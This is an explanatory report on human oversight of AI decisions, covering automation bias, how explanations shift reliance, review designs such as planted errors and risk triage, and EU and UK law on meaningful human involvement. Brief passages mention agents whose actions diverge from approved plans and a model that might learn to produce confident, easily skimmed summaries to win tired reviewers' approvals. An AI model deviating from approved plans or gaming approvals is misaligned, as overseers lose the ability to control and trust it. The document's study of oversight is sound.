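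Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators without AI made the same choice as the model 54% of the time, while both groups with AI agreed with it about 75% of the time. The explanations seem to have mainly changed which recommendations people followed, a problem that an overall approval rate would have hidden.

Fluent explanations can make people defer to AI more, because reading an explanation feels like checking the decision. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that researchers describe an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a decision because they have read a convincing account of it. An explanation also gives an unsure evaluator a ready-made justification, which may matter more for rejections because they commit no money and are easier to defend.

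Eye tracking offers some support for the idea that people read an AI's explanation instead of checking its advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. But people accepted the AI's advice about as often with explanations as without them, so looking less at the evidence doesn't always make people defer to the AI more.

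In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that, on a simpler task, explanations led people to defer to an AI more often but not to make better decisions. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. The AI was right about 70% of the time. People followed its predictions more often when these came with a neutrally worded explanation, but their accuracy did not improve, apparently because they also followed more of the wrong predictions. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive raised reliance less than neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

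The length of an explanation may matter too. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, 2026), 124 people judged the political leaning of news articles with AI help. The odds of switching to another answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. Because political leaning is partly a matter of opinion, this is evidence that people deferred to the AI rather than that they made errors.

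### Explanations that people can check

Explanations worked much better on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time, and people who also saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time. The AI alone was right 60% of the time.

The gain came from correct overrides. People given explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers and overrode 10.8% of its right ones. Since the AI was wrong 40% of the time, the corrections added 19 percentage points to its accuracy and the mistaken overrides subtracted about 6.5.

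The same research also produced a less favourable result. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw an explanation and 37.5% when they saw the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. The differences between the kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers removed the word "persuasion" from their paper's original title, "The Persuasion Paradox", and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

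A plausible reason for the conflict is that readers can check a logical argument against the question in front of them, but not a claim that a health start-up will struggle to find customers. Checking also has to be easier than doing the whole task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading test in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as answering the question without help, and people simply accepted the AI's decision.

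Developers can also train explanations to help people decide correctly. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this using data on how people respond to explanations. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. They were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone and 63.8% with the trained explanations. The five other kinds of explanation tested helped with human-written texts but never raised accuracy on AI-written ones above 50%. The method needs many examples with known answers, which a contest for new ideas doesn't have.

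Designers shouldn't judge an explanation by how many overrides it provokes. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people suspected bias when an AI's explanations highlighted gender. They therefore overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, but those overrides were no more accurate.

### Questions, critiques and the case for each side

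An AI tool can ask the user questions instead of giving arguments. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested this with 108 people who answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then got one of six kinds of support. One kind was AI-written questions about the AI's suggestion.

The questions produced a borderline rise in engagement (p = 0.058) and no significant gain in accuracy (p = 0.302). Showing the AI's confidence raised both. But each group had only 18 people and was compared mainly with its own earlier answers, so the study can't establish that confidence figures work better than questions. It does show how much people overrelied on the AI. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 right answers they had already given on their own.

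Questions from the AI take time to answer, and users can answer them carelessly. They also direct users' attention to whatever the AI asks about, which gives the tool some influence over what they consider.

Showing the strongest case for each option would address the one-sidedness that the Greenfields analysts faced. According to Okoone, Lane and colleagues propose showing reasons both to accept and to reject a submission, but they haven't tested this. Reviewers would have more to read, and the format could make a settled question look open. If a birth certificate proves that an applicant is old enough for a pension, a polished argument to the contrary only confuses the reviewer.

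Removing the AI's recommendation may not lead to better decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians who saw a recommended treatment chose the best one 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for physicians who saw only a list of options to avoid. Neither group differed significantly from physicians without AI. Following the recommendations every time would have led to the best treatment in fewer than a third of cases. Physicians may find it easier to examine and reject one proposal than to work from a list of warnings.

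Two arguments from one model also amount to only one source of evidence. If the model misreads a payslip, its cases for and against may both start from the wrong income. Reviewers need something the model didn't write, such as the payslip itself or an employer's record. Opening each document takes time, but it gives them an independent standard for checking the model's arguments.

Microsoft Research's *Tools for Thought* (2024) describes a broader approach under the slogan "AI should challenge, not obey". One prototype offers critiques and alternatives while the user works. The researchers warn that too much friction will frustrate users, but that users will ignore a tool that adds too little. In one of their studies, 15 professionals tried two tools for keeping meetings on track. They found pop-up questions effective but socially disruptive, and preferred a display they could glance at.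 In another, 18 people who described their goals to an AI before a meeting discovered concerns they had overlooked. These reactions are encouraging, but they don't show whether such tools help people catch wrong AI output.

### Deciding which outputs need a person

Better screens won't help reviewers who have only seconds for each output. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI was prone to or concentrate on borderline grades.

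Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility applies the same idea to whole systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people step in at points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and that agents be given more freedom as they perform well. Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes for 100 outputs, or three minutes each. If only 20 of them could do serious or lasting harm, the reviewer can let the other 80 run unreviewed and spend 15 minutes on each of the 20.

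Every error among the 80 gets through, including dangerous outputs that the sorting rule misclassified as harmless. Sampling can limit this. If reviewers thoroughly check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for calendar entries but far too high for prescriptions. The Consensus does not test its advice. In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules let more overreach through, so sorting can also make review worse.

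*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, collects many such proposals but tests none of them. An agent could stop for explicit verification before any consequential step, and perhaps show alternatives. It could also finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together, so that the reviewer sees how they fit, though this would be too late for steps that can't be reversed.

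Reviewing a plan beforehand avoids that delay, and developers send plans back far more often than they refuse single commands. But a good plan doesn't guarantee good execution. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A tool would therefore also have to compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and stop when they diverge, but this proposal is also untested.

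Undo helps when people notice errors late. An office can restore a payment it wrongly stopped, but it can't give a tenant back a flat that someone else has since rented. Delaying decisions like that gives people time to object before they take effect. But the delay also holds up every correct decision, and it achieves nothing if nobody reviews the decisions in that time.

### Planting errors to measure review

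An organisation can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command worked the same way. The system must withdraw each planted error after the review, whatever the reviewer decides.

Airports have long done something similar, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. In 2013 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether a burst of frequent threats makes screeners more alert. They had 125 newly trained US screeners check simulated bags. At most 5% of the bags in the first three rounds contained a threat. In the fourth round half did, and screeners learned after each bag whether they had been right.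 When threats became rare again in the fifth round, screeners found more of them than in the first three.

Practice may explain part of that improvement, because the fifth round always came last. The screeners also became more willing to report a threat, which tends to cause more needless bag searches. Still, the experiment suggests that planted errors can be used to counter the habit of expecting that nothing is wrong, as well as for measurement.

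Planted errors could also make careful work worth rewarding. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have found that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. A simple calculation shows why. Let *e* be the share of outputs with errors, *g* the rise in the detection rate when a reviewer is careful, *c* the cost of that care per output, and *B* a bonus for each error caught. Care pays off for the reviewer only if

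*B* > *c* / (*e* × *g*)

Suppose checking an output carefully takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and raises the chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points. If 5% of outputs contain errors, the bonus for each error caught has to exceed $40 to make care worthwhile. If only 0.1% do, it has to exceed $2,000. Planting errors in another 2% of outputs lowers that figure to about $95. The employer would also have to penalise false alarms, or reviewers could earn the bonus by rejecting everything.

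A reviewer who catches eight of ten planted errors may have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Results for a whole team, which pool more planted errors, are therefore more useful than a monthly score for each person. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the same few kinds keep appearing.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use in performance reviews. Staff would then have a reason to hunt for planted errors instead of reviewing well. The alternative is often to rely on approvals, but if developers train a model on approvals from tired reviewers, Mitchell and colleagues argue, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. They don't show that this has happened.

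### Time, authority and reward

Reviewers who notice an error may still let it pass if objecting is more work than agreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes requiring reviewers to document their reasons for accepting an output as well as for overriding it, limiting workloads so that they have time to deliberate, and auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. The proposal is untested, and staff who must write a reason every time may copy the AI's reasoning instead of giving their own.

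Mitchell and colleagues would also choose reviewers who know the subject well enough to evaluate the output and don't benefit from its approval. Employers should drop targets that reward volume. Enforcing breaks and dividing long tasks between people in shifts would address fatigue. These measures take staff time, but unlike warnings and reflective questions, they don't depend on a tired person noticing that they are tired. Training is harder to assess. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people what kinds of errors to expect, but the trial of AI-trained physicians couldn't show whether their course helped.

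Even a well-placed reviewer sees only one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore propose spreading oversight across several layers, in a framework they developed from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports as they appear. A developer watches results over weeks for signs that the AI is getting worse, and can retrain it. A compliance officer checks the system against legal and contractual duties and can demand changes.

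Someone in the developer's position might have noticed sooner that the AI in the heart-sound trial was failing. The framework also requires organisations to assign oversight instead of assuming that whoever uses the tool will do it.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success. People may take over when the AI fails, catch its individual errors, or work with it to get better results than either would alone. An organisation should decide which of these it needs, because a person who can take over in an emergency may not improve everyday decisions. The framework is a planning template whose value in practice is still untested. It also needs more people than a single approval button does, and the people in each layer of review may rely on the other layers.

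### Keeping the skill to notice errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can wear away the skills it depends on. Operators who once ran an industrial process by hand now watched a machine run it. They had to take over when something unusual happened, which called for more skill than routine work, but they got less practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the operators of that time had learned by doing the job manually, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience.

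A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found evidence that doctors can lose skill at colonoscopy after working with AI. It covered experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

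The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop of six percentage points. The true drop could also plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study measured how well doctors found growths unaided, not how well they corrected the AI. But doctors who have become worse at seeing growths will probably also be worse at noticing those the AI has missed.

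The obvious remedy is regular work without AI, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. If the AI improves results, though, patients in the unassisted sessions lose that benefit. Practising on past cases with known outcomes would avoid this, but it would take time away from current patients. It is not yet known whether either kind of practice preserves the ability to catch AI errors.

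### Letting software do some of the checking

Some checks may not need a person. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of academic articles with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. But they also mention a comparison of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed points than ChatGPT. Where software does find more errors than people, insisting on a human check for its own sake lets more errors through.

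*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that automated checks and limits on what a system may do can direct people's attention to decisions with greater potential impact. Software can do repetitive checks, such as verifying sums and dates or finding missing signatures. Reviewers then have more attention for questions that need judgment, such as whether a family's circumstances are exceptional.

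This seems right for checks with clear answers, but it has limits. A checker built on the same model may repeat the same mistakes, so it should use separate data where possible. Bainbridge's point also applies, because people who see only the hardest cases lose the routine practice that helps them recognise an unusual one. A day of nothing but hard decisions is also exhausting. Having people decide a random sample of ordinary cases gives them some practice and tests the automated check.

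### Redesigning a caseworker's screen

Suppose a city agency gives emergency help with rent to people who currently earn less than $1,800 a month. An AI reads each application and recommends granting or refusing it. The caseworker sees the recommendation, a fluent paragraph of reasons, a large "Accept" button and a small "Override" link to a long form. The caseworker has six working hours to review 60 applications, or six minutes for each.

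One applicant's employer cut her hours two months ago. Her last two monthly payslips show $1,300, and the ten before that show $2,320. The AI averages all 12, gets $2,150 and recommends refusal. Its paragraph explains the $1,800 income limit correctly but doesn't mention the cut in hours. A hurried caseworker who checks the paragraph for mistakes will find that $2,150 is above the limit.

The agency could change the screen and the work around it as follows.

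| Change | Problem it should fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks sums, dates and missing documents against payroll records | Routine checks use up the caseworker's attention | The records may be wrong or out of date |
| Clear grants go through automatically, apart from a random sample, and people decide the rest | Six minutes is too short to examine a refusal | The agency pays some wrong grants |
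| The payslips appear first, and the caseworker enters the applicant's current income before seeing the recommendation | The caseworker has no figure of their own to compare with the AI's | Extra time, with mixed evidence of benefit |
| The key facts replace the paragraph, each with a link to its source: "12-month average $2,150; latest month $1,300" | Fluent prose hides the choice of months | Less context for unusual cases |
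| A line states what would reverse the result: "Eligible if only recent months count" | The AI argues for one outcome | It may raise doubts about sound refusals |
| Granting and refusing take the same number of clicks and one sentence of explanation | Disagreeing is more work than agreeing | Staff may reuse stock sentences |
| Refusals wait two days, and a colleague reviews a sample of them | Nobody can easily undo an eviction | Slower decisions |
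| The system plants known errors and reports the results by team | The agency doesn't know its detection rate | Time, and the discomfort of monitoring |

On the new screen, the caseworker enters $1,300 and then sees the AI's figure of $2,150. The caseworker quickly finds that the two figures differ because they are based on different months. The agency's rule refers to current earnings, so the caseworker grants the application and notes why. A developer who later sees several such notes can correct how the AI calculates income, which no single override would do.

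The timetable works only if enough applications are clear grants. Suppose 36 of the 60 are. The caseworker checks six of those at ten minutes each, decides the other 24 applications at 12 minutes each, and reviews one planted case in 12 minutes. That fills the same six hours and doubles the time for each difficult application. If only ten were clear grants, the agency would have to hire more caseworkers or give each difficult application less time.

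Most of these changes are untested in this setting, and some could make review worse. The agency should give the new arrangement to a random half of its caseworkers and plant the same errors in the recommendations both halves review. It should then compare how many errors each half catches, how many correct recommendations they overturn, and how long applicants wait. If the new arrangement does better, the agency could then remove one change at a time to see which ones help enough to keep.

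## What does the law require of a person who can override?

European Union law would limit how an agency like this one could have its caseworkers review an AI's recommendations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, so a court may have to consider whether the person who clicked "Accept" took any real part in the decision. The AI Act goes further and requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, but those duties don't start until December 2027.

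### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan can. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

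Europe's data protection authorities interpret "solely" automated decisions to include those with only token human involvement. Their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, revised in 2018, require human involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automatically generated profile without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Under this interpretation, a lender couldn't pay someone to click "Accept" all day and then claim that a human made every decision. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show organisations how regulators read the law.

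In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts and supplied the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score. It told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

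The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The referring German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, applicants would have had nobody to question about the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything.

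The judgment doesn't define "strongly". A lender that treats the score as one factor among several, and often departs from it, is probably outside the rule. Whether the rule applies depends on how far the score determines the result, and so roughly on how much influence the human actually has.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why a signature doesn't show that a person influenced a decision. They distinguish a person who acts as a gate, without whom the process produces no decision, from one who acts as a switch and can change a process that would otherwise run by itself. A compulsory sign-off makes the person a gate, even if it is routine. A clerk who approves every loan file unread is therefore needed for each loan but doesn't influence who gets one.

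### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of things like a person's reliability or finances. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

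This puts the idea behind the European guidelines into statute, but a lender that fails the test faces fewer restrictions than it would in the EU. An EU lender whose review turns out to be nominal needs one of the three permitted grounds. A British lender can generally automate significant decisions as long as it informs applicants, lets them respond, and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. British law sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

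A British lender could therefore remove a token reviewer and spend the money on handling complaints. Applicants might be better off with a careful review after a refusal than a careless one before it, but only if they know they can ask for it.

### What Article 14 asks for

The AI Act mainly addresses whether people can correct a system. Its high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and some built into regulated products such as medical devices. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its human overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate.

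| Part of Article 14(4) | What overseers must be able to do | Example for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the model has seen few self-employed applicants, and notice a sudden jump in refusals |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Realise that a firm "refuse" may discourage a look at the file |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "12% risk" means one late payment or losing the whole loan |
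| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Grant a loan the AI would refuse |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | Suspend the recommendations when the income data is corrupted |

An edit or reject button covers only part of this list, because the first three items concern what the person knows.

Item (b) is the law's most direct response to overreliance, but it requires only that people be able to stay aware of the tendency, not that they resist it. A training slide might satisfy this requirement. Awareness did not help the writers who knew their autocomplete was slanted, though a warning helped people who could check images for themselves. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with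 AI help.

But Article 14 also opens with a more demanding requirement, that people can "effectively" oversee the system. A regulator could argue that an interface fails this requirement if trained staff regularly miss the system's errors, even if they have all read the warning.

The rules are most specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Both people may still make the same mistake if they see the same high-confidence match.

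### What employers must do, and when

Article 14 is mainly about how the provider, usually the developer, builds the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the instructions and monitor how the system works. If there is reason to think the system presents a risk, the deployer must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

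"Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but the Act doesn't limit caseloads. Under a special rule, banks meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes.

Enforcing these duties will be difficult because inspectors can see procedures more easily than judgement. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that Article 14 requires a real ability to override, but that records mostly show that someone was assigned and trained. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. Such a chart can show who is responsible for review, but not whether that person has reviewed anything.

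These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

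If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A bank could keep using an unchanged credit model after December 2027 without meeting these duties. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, so a European rent agency with an existing system might have more than three years left. The GDPR applies to both the bank and the agency in the meantime.

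### A loan officer who agrees 98% of the time

Suppose a bank's AI assesses 1,000 loan applications and recommends granting 700 and refusing 300. A loan officer has the final say and follows 980 of the recommendations. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act limits how often the officer may follow the AI, and a rate of 98% could reflect a good model and a careful officer.

It matters which 20 recommendations the officer rejected. If all 20 were recommendations to grant a loan, everyone the AI recommended refusing was refused. A refused applicant could argue that the AI had made the decision, because its negative recommendations always led to refusal, much as poor SCHUFA scores almost always did. If all 20 were recommendations to refuse, about 7% of the people the AI would have turned down got a loan because of the officer. That would be good evidence that the officer influenced the outcomes, especially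 if the officer relied on facts the AI didn't have.

The bank could then look for further evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests real review | Suggests nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | The officer opens payslips and bank statements before deciding | The officer closes most files within seconds |
| Written reasons | They mention details from the applicant's documents | They repeat the AI's explanation |
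| Authority | An override takes effect immediately | A manager must approve it, and it counts against the officer's targets |
| Planted errors | The officer rejects most of them | The officer accepts most of them |
| Old files with a randomly assigned recommendation | Decisions mostly follow the documents | Decisions mostly follow the recommendation |

The test with old files measures influence most directly. The bank could take 200 closed applications, remove the names, and attach a "grant" or "refuse" recommendation to each by coin toss. If the officer grants 55% of those marked "grant" and 45% of those marked "refuse", a "grant" recommendation raises the grant rate by 10 percentage points. If the figures are 90% and 10%, it raises the rate by 80 points, and the bank would struggle to argue that the officer decides.

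An officer should give weight to advice from an accurate model, so the test reveals more when the documents clearly contradict the recommendation. Good average results also don't prove that the officer reviewed a particular applicant's file. Article 22 protects individuals, so the bank needs records for each case.

If the officer's review turned out to be nominal, the bank would have to justify its decisions as automated ones. If the recommendation came from an outside credit agency, the agency might also be held responsible for it, as SCHUFA was.

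### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to catch algorithms' mistakes, although research suggested that people mostly can't. The promise of oversight gives officials and the public a false sense of security and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who should have stopped it.

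Green would move the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal. A city, for example, couldn't answer concerns about a benefits algorithm just by promising that a caseworker will check each result.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named misplaced blame of this kind in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely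 practised for. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, though years of automation had helped leave them unprepared.

A veto can affect who pays when software makes a mistake. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That division can be fair if the doctor can examine the patient and discover the error, but it is much less fair if the doctor can't check the software's reasoning or the data it used. Other cases may be decided differently, as Bettelheim also quotes a researcher who finds that US courts increasingly hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

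The evidence only partly supports Green's premise. People miss many AI errors, but the LSAT experiment and the study of eye doctors suggest that review can work when people can check the answer. It is also hard to show that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad systems, since some would have adopted them anyway. The AI Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone. Article 14 treats it partly as protection against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. But those risks may be the hardest for a person to notice, which makes Green's demand for evidence more pressing.

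### Reasons to keep the veto

A human reviewer can make a decision easier to challenge, even if they rarely improve its accuracy. A loan officer can explain a refusal to the applicant, and a manager or judge can question the officer about it. The bank is still responsible for choosing the AI, but the officer can fairly be held responsible for the part of the decision they controlled.

People also need someone who can deal with circumstances the system wasn't designed for. A loan applicant may have earned nothing for a year because she was caring for her dying father. A model trained on past loans might treat the gap as a sign of unstable work, while an officer who reads her letter and new employment contract can see that the gap has ended. The better bail judges made good use of details the algorithm ignored, but most judges didn't, so allowing exceptions also allows bad ones.

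Appeals direct reviewers' attention to the refusals that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 30 of the bank's 300 refusals are wrong. If half of the people wrongly refused appeal, and one in ten of the others do, the bank receives 42 appeals, of which 15 are justified. The share of wrong refusals among the cases reviewed is then 36% instead of 10%, and a reviewer can spend seven times as long on each case as they could when reviewing all 300. Applicants also know their own circumstances and can point out what the AI got wrong.

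The other 15 people who were wrongly refused get no help, and they may be the ones with the least time or confidence to complain. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) criticises debates about oversight for focusing on the professional who uses the AI and neglecting the person it affects. That person needs a chance to understand and question the decision. A clear notice explaining how to appeal may help them more than another confirmation window on the officer's screen.

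### The price of disagreeing with an AI

The law can also discourage people from using a veto. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice case if they miss something an AI found. The article's figures come from an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

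In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. In the other case, the radiologist missed lung cancer that the AI had found, and 78.7% sided with the patient. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

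Jurors may reasonably blame a radiologist more for ignoring a correct warning than for missing a bleed without one. But the radiologist was wrong in every version, and jurors knew it. A doctor who rejects a false alarm won't be sued for it, but won't get credit in court either. Ordering another scan is usually safer for the doctor, even if the patient doesn't need it.

A simple calculation shows how this could change what doctors do. Let *q* be the probability that the AI's warning is right, *s* the chance of being sued if the doctor wrongly rejects it, *r* the chance of losing the case, *L* the cost of losing, and *c* the cost to the doctor of ordering another test. A doctor who thought only about liability would order the test whenever

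*q* > *c* / (*s* × *r* × *L*)

If *r* rises from 56% to 72.9%, this threshold falls by almost a quarter. A doctor who would have ordered a test once the chance of a bleed reached 10% would now order it at about 7.7%. Real doctors care about their patients as well as lawsuits, so the change would probably be smaller. The pressure is also only towards ordering more tests, because a doctor who sees a bleed that the AI has missed can order a test without this risk.

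Disagreeing with an AI doesn't always count against a doctor. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after receiving either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended one of the doses, and the doctor had followed or rejected its advice. The 1,202 American participants used a seven-point scale to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

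| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose lost both gains, and the rating dropped from 5.45 to 4.74. A doctor who rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose lost the AI's support but gained the protection of standard care, so the rating hardly changed. German physicians, whose profession supplies the experts German courts rely on, also judged doctors more harshly for rejecting standard advice. The legal risk may therefore be greatest for a doctor who has good reason to think that both the AI and the usual treatment are wrong for a particular patient.

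Whether a doctor reads a scan before seeing the AI's warning can also affect how jurors judge a mistake. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist read it both before and after the warning. Hospitals may therefore have doctors make their own judgment before seeing the AI's for legal protection, although the evidence that this makes doctors more accurate is mixed.

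All these results come from invented cases, and real lawsuits over AI are still rare. In June 2026 the head of the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US had seen almost none, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Fear of lawsuits can still affect doctors. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named the fear of being sued as a source of stress. It also notes that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A patient's lawyer could use such a record to show which warning the doctor rejected.

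In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products they used as intended harm patients. Such a law could spare doctors blame for errors they couldn't have found. But if it protected doctors who followed the AI and not those who rejected its advice after careful thought, disagreeing would become even riskier than following the AI.
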